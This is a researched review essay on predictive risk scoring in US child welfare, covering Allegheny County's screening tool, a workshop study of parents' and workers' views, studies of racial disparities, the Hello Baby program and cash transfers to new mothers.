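# Haiyi Zhu and colleagues on alternatives to risk prediction in child welfare

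## Risk scores in child welfare and how the study questioned them

In the United States, public child welfare agencies receive reports of child abuse or neglect, investigate families and can ask a court to remove a child from home. Some agencies use predictive risk models, which apply statistics to government records to score how likely a family is to have a recorded outcome that the agency treats as a sign of abuse or neglect. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 35 people who had been through the child welfare system, worked in it or otherwise knew it whether agencies should use such models at all, and what data and technology could do for families instead. Haiyi Zhu of Carnegie Mellon University is the last of the paper's eight authors.

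Researchers had talked to parents and social workers about these models before, but mostly about how to build or run them better. Zhu and colleagues call their study the first in academic machine learning and human-computer interaction (the study of how people and computers work together) to ask the people affected whether the models should be used at all. They add that activists and legal scholars had been arguing about that question for some time.

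### From the hotline call to the decision

The longest-running model of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. Some people who call the county's hotline, such as teachers, are mandated reporters, meaning the law requires them to report suspected abuse or neglect. If an allegation meets the state's criteria for abuse, the county must investigate, whatever the model predicts. Most calls concern a more general risk of harm. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), these made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017. The county can investigate or dismiss these reports, and making that choice is called screening.

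A call screener writes down the allegation, checks the names against the county's data warehouse, adds anyone else in the household and runs the AFST, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends investigation or dismissal. A supervisor has the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the decision. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the developers' account of the model's second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report that the model calculates risk scores from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records, and from the type of allegation. The first version also used records of public benefits such as food assistance, but the developers dropped them because the data had changed over time. Race is not an input, though the county concedes that other inputs,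 including criminal history, are correlated with it.

The developers trained the model to predict whether a court would order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. They used 45,801 past records, each covering one child in one report that the county had investigated, with 451 possible predictors per record. They fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and kept the rest for testing. They used LASSO regression, which discards predictors that add little, and kept 126 of them. They then ranked the predictions and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 places a child in the top five percent for predicted risk of removal, but it doesn't give the probability of removal. If a report names several children, the screener sees only the highest score among them.

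The developers measured accuracy by comparing pairs of children. In a randomly chosen pair where one child was later removed and the other was not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The AFST predicts removal as a proxy for maltreatment, which agencies rarely observe directly. Its first version also used a second proxy, whether someone would report the child again after the county had dismissed a first report. The developers dropped that one, partly because repeated calls can come out of a custody dispute, and partly because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage. They acknowledge a similar worry about removal, that a model trained on the child welfare system's actions may predict those actions rather than the danger to the child. The county responds that removal is "reasonably independent"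 of the agency because a judge orders it, with lawyers for every side. The developers also compared scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores had more injury visits.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years." But the developers trained the model on removals of children from their homes. Much of the dispute over such tools is about how closely removals correspond to harm.

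For some reports, screeners do not see the numerical score. Under the rules as of April 2024 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 in the household puts the report under a "high-risk protocol," and the software defaults to investigation. A score of 1 to 12 with every child aged seven or older puts it under a "low-risk protocol," and the software defaults to dismissal. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. In the tool's first full year, they sent only 63 percent of reports with a "mandatory" score to investigation. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

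These thresholds change over time. In 2019, the low-risk protocol covered only scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12. The county can therefore adjust how strongly the tool influences decisions without changing the model.

### The argument over scoring families

The most practical reason for a tool like this is the volume of reports. Allegheny's hotline staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Before 2016 they already had access to the records that feed the AFST, and the county required them to review what was relevant, but they didn't have time to read and weigh it all. When researchers scored past reports, they found that the county had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, and one percent of those investigations led to foster care within two years. The county had also dismissed one in four of the highest-risk reports. When it did investigate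 reports in that group, half of the children entered foster care. A score that weighs the same records the same way every time ought to reduce both kinds of mistake.

Foster care is the outcome the model predicts, so this comparison somewhat favors the model. Evidence from outside the agency's own records counts for more. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), hospitalizations for child injuries fell by 21 percent when workers had an algorithm's support. Consistency is harder to demonstrate. The county's first evaluation found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but it covered only 11 screeners, so it could have detected only a very large change.

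Defenders of the models also ask what the alternative is. In most of the country it is a diagnostic checklist, a fixed list of questions that a worker answers to reach a risk level. Agencies have used these for decades, and about two thirds of states have some version of one called Structured Decision Making. The county's complaints about checklists are reasonable ones. A checklist has to be short, so it leaves things out; some of its questions call for subjective answers; workers make errors filling it in; and hardly anyone has tested the lists against local conditions. Devansh Saxena and colleagues, in *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022), compared the scores from another checklist, which over 30 states had adopted, with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in, and found that the two often failed to match. In California, researchers set a predictive model beside the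 Structured Decision Making tool. Of the children the model placed in its top seven percent, 74.9 percent went into foster care, against 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist rated highest. (Allegheny itself had no checklist before the AFST, so there the comparison is with unaided judgment.)

Critics argue first that records of jail, probation and earlier reports reflect where police and mandated reporters have been looking, so a model that learns from them may carry old discrimination forward. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had AFST scores of 15 or more, against 39 percent of white children. That gap doesn't by itself prove bias, since risk may differ between groups, but removal rates can't show whether it does if removals are themselves biased. Some tools have also worked badly. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers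 Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, note that Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped commercial models after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked.

Other critics would object even to an accurate model. They believe that child welfare agencies mainly police poor, Black and Indigenous families, and that the help they offer mostly disguises this. If they are right, a more accurate score would only help agencies target that policing more efficiently. Researchers can't test this objection by asking people how to improve a model.

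### Zhu's route to the question

Zhu is an associate professor of human-computer interaction at a university in Pittsburgh, which is in Allegheny County. Zhu's earlier work on child welfare was aimed at improving the tools. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, including Zhu, interviewed 12 parents and social workers as the participants explored a model's predictions on screen. The participants considered three definitions of fairness: leaving a trait such as race out of the model, flagging equal shares of each group as high-risk, or making errors at equal rates across groups. They slightly preferred the last. When they compared individual cases, they mostly disagreed about who deserved the same treatment.

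A year later, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, again including Zhu, published *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors who used the AFST. Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had withheld the details for fear that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted, so the workers made a game of guessing scores and reran reports with a family member left out to see what changed. Several thought the model predicted the wrong thing, since their job was to judge whether a child was safe now and the score concerned removal within two years. One pointed out that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove children. The paper recommends better training, explanation and design.

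Stapleton worked on both papers. In their 2022 article on racial disparities, Cheng, Stapleton, Zhu and their co-authors also acknowledged critics who say that debates about an algorithm's fairness don't address structural problems, but they still saw some merit in those debates. The workshop paper, which came out two months later, focuses on the critics' concern.

### Seven workshops

Zhu and colleagues recruited 23 people by sending an online form to contacts who worked in child welfare or taught in schools of social work and asking them to pass it on. They recruited another 13 through an organization in the Northeast for impacted parents, meaning parents whom an agency has investigated or whose children it has removed. They excluded the responses of one person who attended only part of a session, which left 35 participants. Each participant received $50.

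Of the 35 participants, 14 said they were impacted parents, and 20 had worked for a child welfare agency or had education in child social work. These groups overlap, partly because the parents' organization also trains parent advocates. The rest included attorneys, psychologists, a teacher and two doctoral students who study public algorithms. Only two participants had much technical knowledge of the models. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California.

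The workshops ran over Zoom with four to seven people in each. They began with a 10-minute briefing, with one diagram of where predictive risk models enter an agency's decisions and another of how developers train them. Participants then discussed three questions for an hour: what an ideal system for protecting children would aim at, what the pros and cons of predictive risk models are, and what workers and interventions would look like in that ideal system. The researchers deliberately mentioned the models only in the second question, which left participants free to talk about the agencies themselves. In the last 20 minutes, each participant wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system and shared two, and the group put together a common list without having to agree on it.

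The authors say they tried to present the models neutrally. Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since objected that nobody showed participants the evidence that such tools narrow racial gaps, which is a fair criticism of a 10-minute briefing. Participants took nearly identical surveys before and after the sessions, and the authors conclude that the sessions did not significantly change anyone's views. But their appendix lists 19 people as moving from "neutral" to disagreement on whether predictive tools would lead to better outcomes. That would be a large shift among 32 respondents, and the paper does not explain it.

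Two of the seven workshops were for impacted parents only, so that they would not have to speak in front of people from the agencies. Leaders of the parents' organization helped run them. The researchers asked participants whether an agency had ever investigated them, but nothing else about their own history with the system, because retelling it can do harm. No agency partnered with the researchers or funded the study. Its independence was limited, though, because one of the eight authors, Alexandra Chouldechova, had earlier published with two of the AFST's developers. Some participants were suspicious despite these precautions, and one wondered aloud whether the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to rehearse their replies to critics.

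The researchers transcribed 10.5 hours of recordings and tagged passages with more than 1,000 short descriptive codes. They then sorted similar codes into clusters and drew themes from them, a standard method called thematic analysis. They published the themes they thought most relevant to technology researchers and left out some that concerned only child welfare. The shared documents stayed up from one workshop to the next, so later groups could read and comment on what earlier groups had written. An idea that turns up in several workshops may therefore not have arisen independently each time.

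Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Stapleton, a white man, led every session, which they accept may have affected what people said. They also grant that self-selection may partly explain why workers and parents agreed so often. People who answer a call passed along by colleagues, or who belong to a parents' advocacy group, are likely to have strong views of the system, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common any opinion is among parents or caseworkers at large. Participants came from across the country, and child welfare differs from place to place, so their answers don't describe any one agency, including Allegheny's. Nobody under 18 took part, and few former foster youth or adoptees did, though the authors say the views of these former foster youth and adoptees may differ from those of parents and workers.

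## Why most participants opposed risk prediction, and what the evidence shows

Of the 32 participants who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes in child welfare, five agreed, and eight were neutral. Stapleton and colleagues also found that 26 participants did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, while one did. Many of these people worked in the system themselves, and the director of a private agency gave her "31 years working in the system" as the reason for her views.

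### How firm was the opposition?

The vote on predictive tools is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix lists 19 people as moving from neutral to disagreement on that question. Nobody changed their answer to the other three questions that appeared in both surveys: whether they trusted agencies to prevent maltreatment, whether they trusted agencies to be unbiased, and whether predictive tools could make decisions more equitable. The authors write that "only 19" people moved and describe this as almost no change.

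The main text does not specify which survey found 19 participants against, 5 in favor and 8 neutral. If the appendix is right that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement, this split can't come from the earlier survey, because at most 11 people would have been neutral then, even counting the three participants missing from the 32. If it comes from the later survey, the 19 who disagreed at the end must be the same 19 who had moved from neutral, so nobody disagreed at the start. The earlier split would then have been 27 neutral, 5 in favor and none against, and all the opposition in the paper would have appeared during the workshops.

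That could mean people were making up their minds as they learned. Only two participants knew much about how the models work, so for many of the others "neutral" may have meant "I don't know what this is." It could also mean the sessions swayed them. The researchers asked about the models' pros as well as their cons, but participants spent an hour with people who mostly distrusted the agencies, and later groups could see what earlier ones had written.

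A reporting slip looks more likely than either. "Only 19" is a strange way to describe 19 people out of 32. Most participants also said afterwards that the workshop had barely changed their views, so if 19 really moved to disagreement, at least four of them must have said they had barely moved. It would also be odd for 19 people to turn against the tools on outcomes while nobody changed their mind about equity. Perhaps someone copied the 19 from the main result into a sentence that needed a much smaller number. The preprint and the published version contain the same sentence, so only the individual answers could settle whether it is a mistake.

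By the end of their session, 19 of 32 people opposed the tools, but their views at the start are uncertain. The evidence that they distrusted the agencies is stronger, because their answers about the agencies stayed the same throughout.

### What participants objected to

Many participants thought a risk score would serve an agency that punishes families more than it supports them. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. She said the agency was supposed to support families, but "I just don't think this tool plays any role in actually supporting families." She expected the tool to bring more monitoring of Black, brown and poor communities. A California caseworker made a similar point, saying that a mother on welfare gets $300 to $400 a month while foster parents in her county get at least $1,000.

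Participants granted that a more efficient agency could be a good thing if it got families out of the system sooner, but they feared it would bring more families in. Workers also worried that if they overruled a high score and a child then died, the score would be used as evidence against them. This gives workers a reason to investigate high-scoring families regardless of what they think of them.

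Another objection was that government records measure the agency's conduct as much as the parent's. A predictive risk model may treat six past cases as a sign of danger, but the private agency's director saw them as six times "where we weren't helpful to a family." On this view, the records would be better used to evaluate agencies. She added that such a history reveals nothing about the people in the family, which goes too far. A child can still be in danger after an agency has failed the family six times, so the history may well predict harm, even though it doesn't separate the parent's part in that harm from the agency's.

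Participants also believed that scores perpetuate existing racial and class bias. A mother who trains other parents as advocates objected to models that use zip codes. If six of her ten neighbors have had a case, she said, the model will predict that she will have one too, regardless of how she treats her children. Several people said a model would not remove workers' biases, because workers can overrule it. Yet some participants firmly opposed letting a model decide alone, and one doctoral student was torn between allowing workers to overrule the model and letting it decide.

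A few participants were more hopeful about risk prediction. A licensing worker who had once been investigated by an agency agreed that discrimination was systemic and that only larger reforms would address it. But the worker said those reforms would take time, and "in the meantime" a model with the right data might "take some of that subjective bias out of it." Three others, all in managerial or administrative jobs, held similar views. Researchers can test this position by checking whether workers with a score treat families more equally than workers without one.

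### The tool alone, and workers with the tool

Cheng and colleagues, a team that included Stapleton and Zhu, compared the decisions of Allegheny County's workers with decisions based on the AFST score alone. They used records from August 2016 to May 2018, covering reports that the county was free to investigate or dismiss. If the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and dismissed the rest, it would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

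In April 2022, county staff told the team that the county used a different dataset and different rules for excluding records, partly because of errors in children's ID numbers. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran every calculation on the county's preferred data. The sample of children after the tool's launch shrank from 51,750 entries to 35,697, and all the percentages changed, but the tool alone was still far more unequal than the workers.

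| Who decides | Investigation rate, Black children | Investigation rate, white children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST (2015–2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the AFST (2016–2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| AFST alone, hypothetical (2016–2018) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Interviews with 13 workers offer a plausible explanation. Nine of them thought the AFST scored families too high when they had a long history with public services and too low when they didn't. The researchers watched one caseworker handle a report about a child who was already incarcerated. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report, since there was no point in investigating the home of a child in state custody. Black families tend to have more of this history, so workers who discount it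 will narrow the racial gap whether or not they are thinking about race. Five caseworkers did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily. One described a boy who needed nine root canals and said his dentist hadn't reported the family "because he's white."

The county disputes part of this account. It says that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without benefits. A supervisor suggested to Cheng and colleagues that workers could still be right about the overall pattern if families on benefits also have more of the other records that raise a score.

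The size of the tool's gap depends on the cutoff used in the hypothetical rule. A cutoff of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, although the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff. The team chose 15 partly because the county would then investigate about as many children as it actually did. In the corrected data, however, the county would investigate 58 percent of all children under the rule, well above the actual rate for either group.

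The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy, which the team had measured by whether a child later entered foster care or someone reported the child again. At first the tool alone seemed more accurate than the workers, by 51.0 percent to 46.5. With the corrected data it was slightly less accurate, by 48.4 percent to 50.4. In response, the researchers withdrew any claim about which is better, and that seems right given the reversal.

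Participants were therefore right that the scores contain a large racial gap, though this comparison can't separate bias from differences in risk. The county has never let the tool decide alone, but Cheng and colleagues tested that case because critics fear an agency might someday automate screening to save money. None of the team is among the AFST's named developers. The county supplied the data and gave the team access to its staff, but the team did the analysis and writing independently.

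### Before and after the tool

To study the effects of adopting the AFST, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared the county's screening decisions before and after August 2016. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, all of which the county could choose to dismiss. They classified a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black children.

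Before the tool, the county investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or about 31 percent. Part of the original gap reflected differences between the reports, such as the type of allegation and the children's ages. When the researchers adjusted for those differences and for the risk score, the original gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1 points, or nearly half.

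The largest change came among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points out of about 9. The software sends most of these reports to investigation unless a supervisor intervenes. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded over time, but for high-scoring reports it stayed down. The default may therefore matter more than the score itself. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found a compatible pattern, in which caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score.

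The racial gap in removals also roughly halved after the AFST was introduced. Before then, reports about Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than reports about white children to lead to removal within three months. Since investigators never see the score, the tool could only have narrowed this gap by changing which families they visited. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for other causes by looking at allegations of abuse, which the county must investigate regardless of the score. A wider change in the county's treatment of Black families should have narrowed the removal gap in those cases too, but it hardly moved. From this comparison, they estimated that the tool reduced the gap by 1.7 points. This estimate is less certain than the others because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5.

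These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two teams make different comparisons. Rittenhouse's team compares workers using the tool with workers before they had it (the top two rows of the table above). Cheng's team mainly compares workers using the tool with the tool alone (the bottom two rows). A tool's recommendations can be more unequal than the decisions of the workers using it and still make those decisions less unequal than before, if workers follow it in some cases and overrule it in others. For example, the tool might flag a white family that workers would once have dismissed, while workers continue to discount a Black family's long record of public services.

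Estimates of how much the tool helped still differ. In the table, the gap between Black and white children fell by only 0.7 points after the launch, well short of 3.3. But the table has only 19 months of data from before the launch, and it counts children, whereas Rittenhouse's team counts reports. Their longer study is better evidence because it could check whether the gap was already closing before the launch, and it found no consistent trend. However, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of its three authors, built the AFST under contract to the county. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county on other projects and their interests in a data analytics company. Other researchers can apply to the county for the data, and a reanalysis by people with no stake in the tool would be useful.

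In the field experiment in *Better Together?*, giving workers a score also reduced racial disparities in investigation. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to Allegheny. In the experiment, the change came among low-risk children, and only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency were Black, while half the reports in Allegheny involve a Black child.

### The county's case, and a complaint about disability

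Allegheny County says the AFST reduces racial disparities. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, its Department of Human Services credits the tool with cutting the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports by 83 percent and the gap in removals among investigated reports by 73 percent. The 2026 article estimates smaller reductions of about 65 percent for the highest-risk investigations and about half for removals across all reports. The county may have taken its figures from an earlier draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, which Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan circulated in September 2022.

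An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned and two Stanford researchers published in 2019, was less favorable. Cheng and colleagues summarize it as finding that the AFST narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) notes that the evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups, which disappointed both supporters and critics. The evaluation's follow-up period was only 17 months.

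The county also defends the tool on practical grounds. Erin Dalton, who directs its human services department, told the Associated Press that workers shouldn't have to make around 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information." Oregon, by contrast, stopped using its own screening algorithm after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for one partly for the same reason.

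Allegheny has kept its tool. The latest version went into service in July 2019, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose article the journal accepted in May 2026. Their data end in September 2019, so nearly all of the favorable evidence concerns earlier versions.

There are also concerns that the AFST could discriminate against families with disabilities. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department had been scrutinizing the tool over these concerns, after civil rights complaints. One reason for concern is that the model uses behavioral health records, and a parent who gets treatment through a public program is more likely to appear in them than one who pays for a private therapist. The inquiry doesn't establish that the tool discriminates against disabled parents, but the racial comparisons can't rule out such discrimination, because a tool could narrow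 the gap between Black and white families and still overstate the risk from disabled parents.

### Where the evidence runs out

Some of the fear about surveillance can be tested. If participants were right that scores would bring more families into the system, the share of reports that the county investigates should have risen. Cheng's team at first found a rise of about 10 percentage points, but it disappeared in the corrected data. According to Child Welfare Monitor, however, the county's 2019 evaluation found that the AFST's arrival halted a downward trend in investigations. The AFST does not seem to have caused a surge in investigations, but it may have kept them from falling further.

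The way the racial gap narrowed is harder to reconcile with what participants wanted. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a dismissal as a mistake if a child on the report entered foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell by 22 percent for reports on white children and 11 percent for reports on Black children, which suggests that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to those investigated. That is progress if investigations protect children, but the mother who lost her child after calling a hotline would not find the agency any more supportive.

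The researchers say they don't know whether investigations protect children. Among the highest-scoring reports, more investigations than before ended with no child entering foster care. Some of those families may have received help early enough to avoid a removal, while others may have gone through a frightening and unnecessary visit, and researchers can't distinguish the two groups by counting removals.

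The objection about records is harder still to test, because the measures of error in these studies come from the child welfare system itself. Rittenhouse's team treats a foster care placement as a sign of severe maltreatment. They acknowledge that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens. That assumption is reasonable for measuring change over time, but it doesn't address the private agency director's complaint that a family's file is largely a history of what the agency did. Testing that complaint would require evidence from outside the agency, such as the hospital injury records that researchers have used elsewhere, though these would only cover harm serious enough to need hospital treatment.

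## What participants wanted instead

In workshops, participants suggested new uses for the data, limits on predictive risk models if agencies keep them, and remedies that need little or no technology. The workshops did not test these proposals, and some came from only two or three people. Governments and researchers elsewhere have tried versions of two of them, which were to use prediction to offer families help and to give families cash.

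### Other uses for the data

Some participants wanted researchers to help families oppose the agencies. They suggested gathering data on parents who had successfully fought an agency, so that others could copy their strategies. They also suggested using records to check the claims agencies make about parents. Stapleton and colleagues write that 12 participants wanted to use data to evaluate the system itself, including its caseworkers, foster homes and services, and the people who report families.

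The earlier example of a family with six past cases shows how this could work. A risk model uses only the number of cases, which raises the family's score if families with many cases lost children more often in the past. The private agency's director wanted to know who the caseworker was each time, what help the family got and how much of it. An analyst could give each case its own row in a table and record whether the family came back to the agency. If families that got help with rent came back less often than similar families that took parenting classes, the agency would learn something about its services. If most of the six cases began with baseless reports, the problem may be the people making the reports.

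Evaluating workers this way is difficult because those who take on the most troubled families will probably see more of them return, so a simple ranking would make these workers look like the worst. A fair comparison would be between workers whose families started out in similar danger. Estimating that danger is roughly the purpose of a risk model, so the evaluators would face the same problem with biased records.

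Two agency employees suggested an algorithm that would advise mandated reporters, such as teachers, whether to report a family or instead contact an organization that could help. They wanted to bring fewer families into the system. But software can't override the legal duty to report, so unless legislators changed the law, as some participants wanted, the tool could only help with cases outside that duty.

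Several participants would have accepted prediction if it were used to decide who got help first. The kinds of help they mentioned were child care, housing, jobs and medical care. The private agency's director proposed finding the three zip codes with the most child welfare cases and persuading large local companies to create well-paid jobs there. Participants who objected to zip codes in risk scores could support this without contradicting themselves, because it doesn't involve judging any parent by their neighbors.

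Others feared that accepting help would expose families to more surveillance. A caseworker said that people with more contact with public systems "are the ones who get reported on constantly," and a mother said this leads communities to hide their struggles. An administrator thought "high need" might be a more comfortable label than "high risk," but other participants didn't want any label from a model. The administrator's agency was already considering prediction for preventive services, and the administrator mentioned Allegheny County's Hello Baby as an example.

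### Hello Baby

Allegheny County launched Hello Baby in 2020 to offer support to every family with a newborn. Mothers learn about it in the hospital, where they receive a postcard they can send back if they don't want the county to score them. Otherwise, the county runs a predictive risk model six weeks after the birth. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) explain that the model uses birth records and data on child welfare, homelessness and criminal justice to predict whether the agency will remove the child from home before age three. The developers left out health records because the county only has them for people who use publicly funded care.

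The score places each family in one of three tiers. Everyone can use the universal services, and outreach workers from neighborhood family centers contact families with moderate needs. The five percent with the highest scores are in the Priority tier. In a grant application, Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (2020) promised these families a trained peer and a second worker to guide them, along with priority access to help such as child care, housing and household goods, until the child turned three. Families can refuse all of this help.

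The developers tested the model on 13,155 births from before the program existed. The agency had removed 19.9 percent of the children in the top tier by age three, and those removed children made up 54 percent of all removals. The paper mislabels the first figure as recall and the second as precision. The model therefore flagged about half of the children who would be removed, but four out of five families it flagged would have kept their children anyway. That error rate would be alarming if a flag led to an investigation, but it is easier to accept if a flag leads only to an offer of help.

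Prediction also did better than simpler rules. Children in the top tier were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, accidents or maltreatment. When the researchers chose a similar number of families by poverty or by the mother's age, the ratio was about 3. Two of the four researchers receive continuing funding for work with the county.

Most Priority families use little of what Hello Baby offers. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby*, a conference paper on how the program ran, that outreach staff had contacted 79 percent of Priority families by 2023. Of the families they reached, 41 percent enrolled, and 36 percent of those who enrolled used further services, mostly case management and help with basic needs. So about 32 in every 100 Priority families enrolled, slightly above the county's goal of 30, and about 12 used the further services.

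In a companion paper also titled *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared children born during the program with children born in the county before it. They found statistically significant falls in investigations and in substantiated investigations, those in which the agency concludes that maltreatment occurred. They did not find a significant fall in foster care placements, the outcome closest to what the model predicts. Because they compared the county only with its own past, other changes around 2020 could explain part of the result, such as the pandemic, which disrupted reporting. The low uptake also makes it harder to credit the program with a countywide change. The researchers say the improvement would have to last before they could make a stronger causal claim.

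Allegheny County DHS's web page *Hello Baby* describes the program as "unaffiliated with child protective services," and community organizations do the outreach. But DHS also oversees the child welfare agency and scores the newborns. Its leaflet for parents (Allegheny County DHS, 2020) says the model estimates how likely a family is to have "future involvement with the County's child welfare system." A parent who already fears the agency may not find the separation very reassuring. A home visitor who is a mandated reporter also still has a duty to report, despite the program's independence.

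The drop in investigations is some evidence against the fear of surveillance, since more monitoring should have increased them. But countywide figures could hide a rise among the relatively few families who enrolled. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare reports about enrolled families with reports about similar families who never heard from the program.

### Limits on the models that remain

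Many participants also suggested rules for agencies that keep the models. They wanted laws to stop agencies from using data or tools for purposes other than the original one. Some wanted to ban the models from decisions about placing children in foster care, and five rejected full automation of any child welfare decision. Participants also wanted models evaluated before use and regularly afterwards, especially for racial bias. One doctoral student warned that a model might narrow the gap between groups while doing more harm to individual families, so an evaluation that measures only the gap could miss that harm.

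Participants also wanted families to have more control over how agencies write policy and use technology. If a model must score families, they said, it should also include data on the agency, such as the caseworker and the services a family received. Otherwise a family that went through six cases without useful help looks the same as one that had intensive support each time. Agencies already collect most of this data, though not on anonymous reporters.

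One participant wanted models to predict families' "strengths and success" instead of failure. If success means that the child stays at home, the model would still rank families in the same order, because a 20 percent chance of removal is an 80 percent chance of staying. To measure strengths, a model would need new information, such as what a parent is doing to keep a child safe, and records of arrests and past reports contain little of that.

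Ten participants wanted models to leave out demographics or zip codes, which they saw as irrelevant to whether someone is a good parent. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with research that uses demographics to reduce disparities, and cite *Fairness through awareness*, a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Suppose people report Black families for things they would overlook in white families. Three past reports would then be weaker evidence of danger for a Black family than for a white one. A model that includes race could learn to give those reports less weight for Black families, while a model without it would have to treat them the same for everyone. But this only works if the outcome the model predicts is reasonably fair. If removals are biased too, a model that includes race could learn to give Black families higher risk scores.

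Agencies could compromise by leaving race out of the score but keeping it on file for evaluations, since nobody can check for racial bias without knowing families' race. This would respect the participants' objection, but researchers could not make the correction they want.

Evidence from human decisions suggests that hiding race may not achieve much by itself. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, studied "blind removals," in which agencies hide a family's race from the people deciding whether to remove a child. They found no evidence that this reduced racial disparities, and removals took substantially longer. There was little disparity to reduce at that stage, because most of the gap in foster care arises earlier, when agencies investigate Black children more often. The result may not carry over to a model that helps decide whom to investigate.

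### Better working conditions, new laws and checklists

Several participants thought agencies could make better decisions by hiring a more diverse staff with more life experience, training and supervising them better, and having teams decide cases together. They also wanted higher pay and smaller caseloads, which they expected would keep experienced workers from leaving. Smaller caseloads would also address the staff's lack of time, one of the main reasons for the AFST. These changes would cost more than running a model, and extra time wouldn't necessarily make workers more consistent.

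Other participants thought the law caused much of the bias. Besides changes to mandated reporting, one mother proposed repealing the Adoption and Safe Families Act, a 1997 federal law that sets deadlines for ending the rights of parents whose children remain in foster care.

Participants disagreed about diagnostic checklists. Some thought checklists would keep workers from relying on hunches. Others said that checklists had their own biases and that workers routinely manipulated them. One caseworker admitted overriding the result "all the time" to get a different response to a report. Workers have experimented with the AFST's inputs too. A therapist preferred tools that prompt a worker to think through the next step with a team, such as a suicide-risk questionnaire. A retired administrator said that the arguments for predictive models sounded just like those made for checklists years earlier.

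### Money for families

Nine participants wanted governments to give money to families and communities instead of spending it on models or agency services. The best recent test of giving cash is the Rx Kids program in Flint, Michigan, which began in January 2024. It offers every expectant mother in the city $7,500 to spend as she likes, with $1,500 paid during pregnancy and $500 a month during the baby's first year. Nearly all of them take it. Because every expectant mother qualifies, nobody has to score families, which avoids one of the participants' main worries about targeted help.

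In *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment*, Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues (2026) compared Flint with other Michigan cities. Their earlier preprint, *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (2025), gives the details. Among Flint babies born from 2021 to 2023, 21.7 percent were the subject of an investigated allegation of maltreatment in their first six months, compared with 15.5 percent of those born in 2024. In 21 cities with broadly similar poverty, size and racial makeup, the rate rose from 19.5 to 20.6 percent. Flint's rate therefore fell by 7.3 percentage points relative to the other cities' rate.

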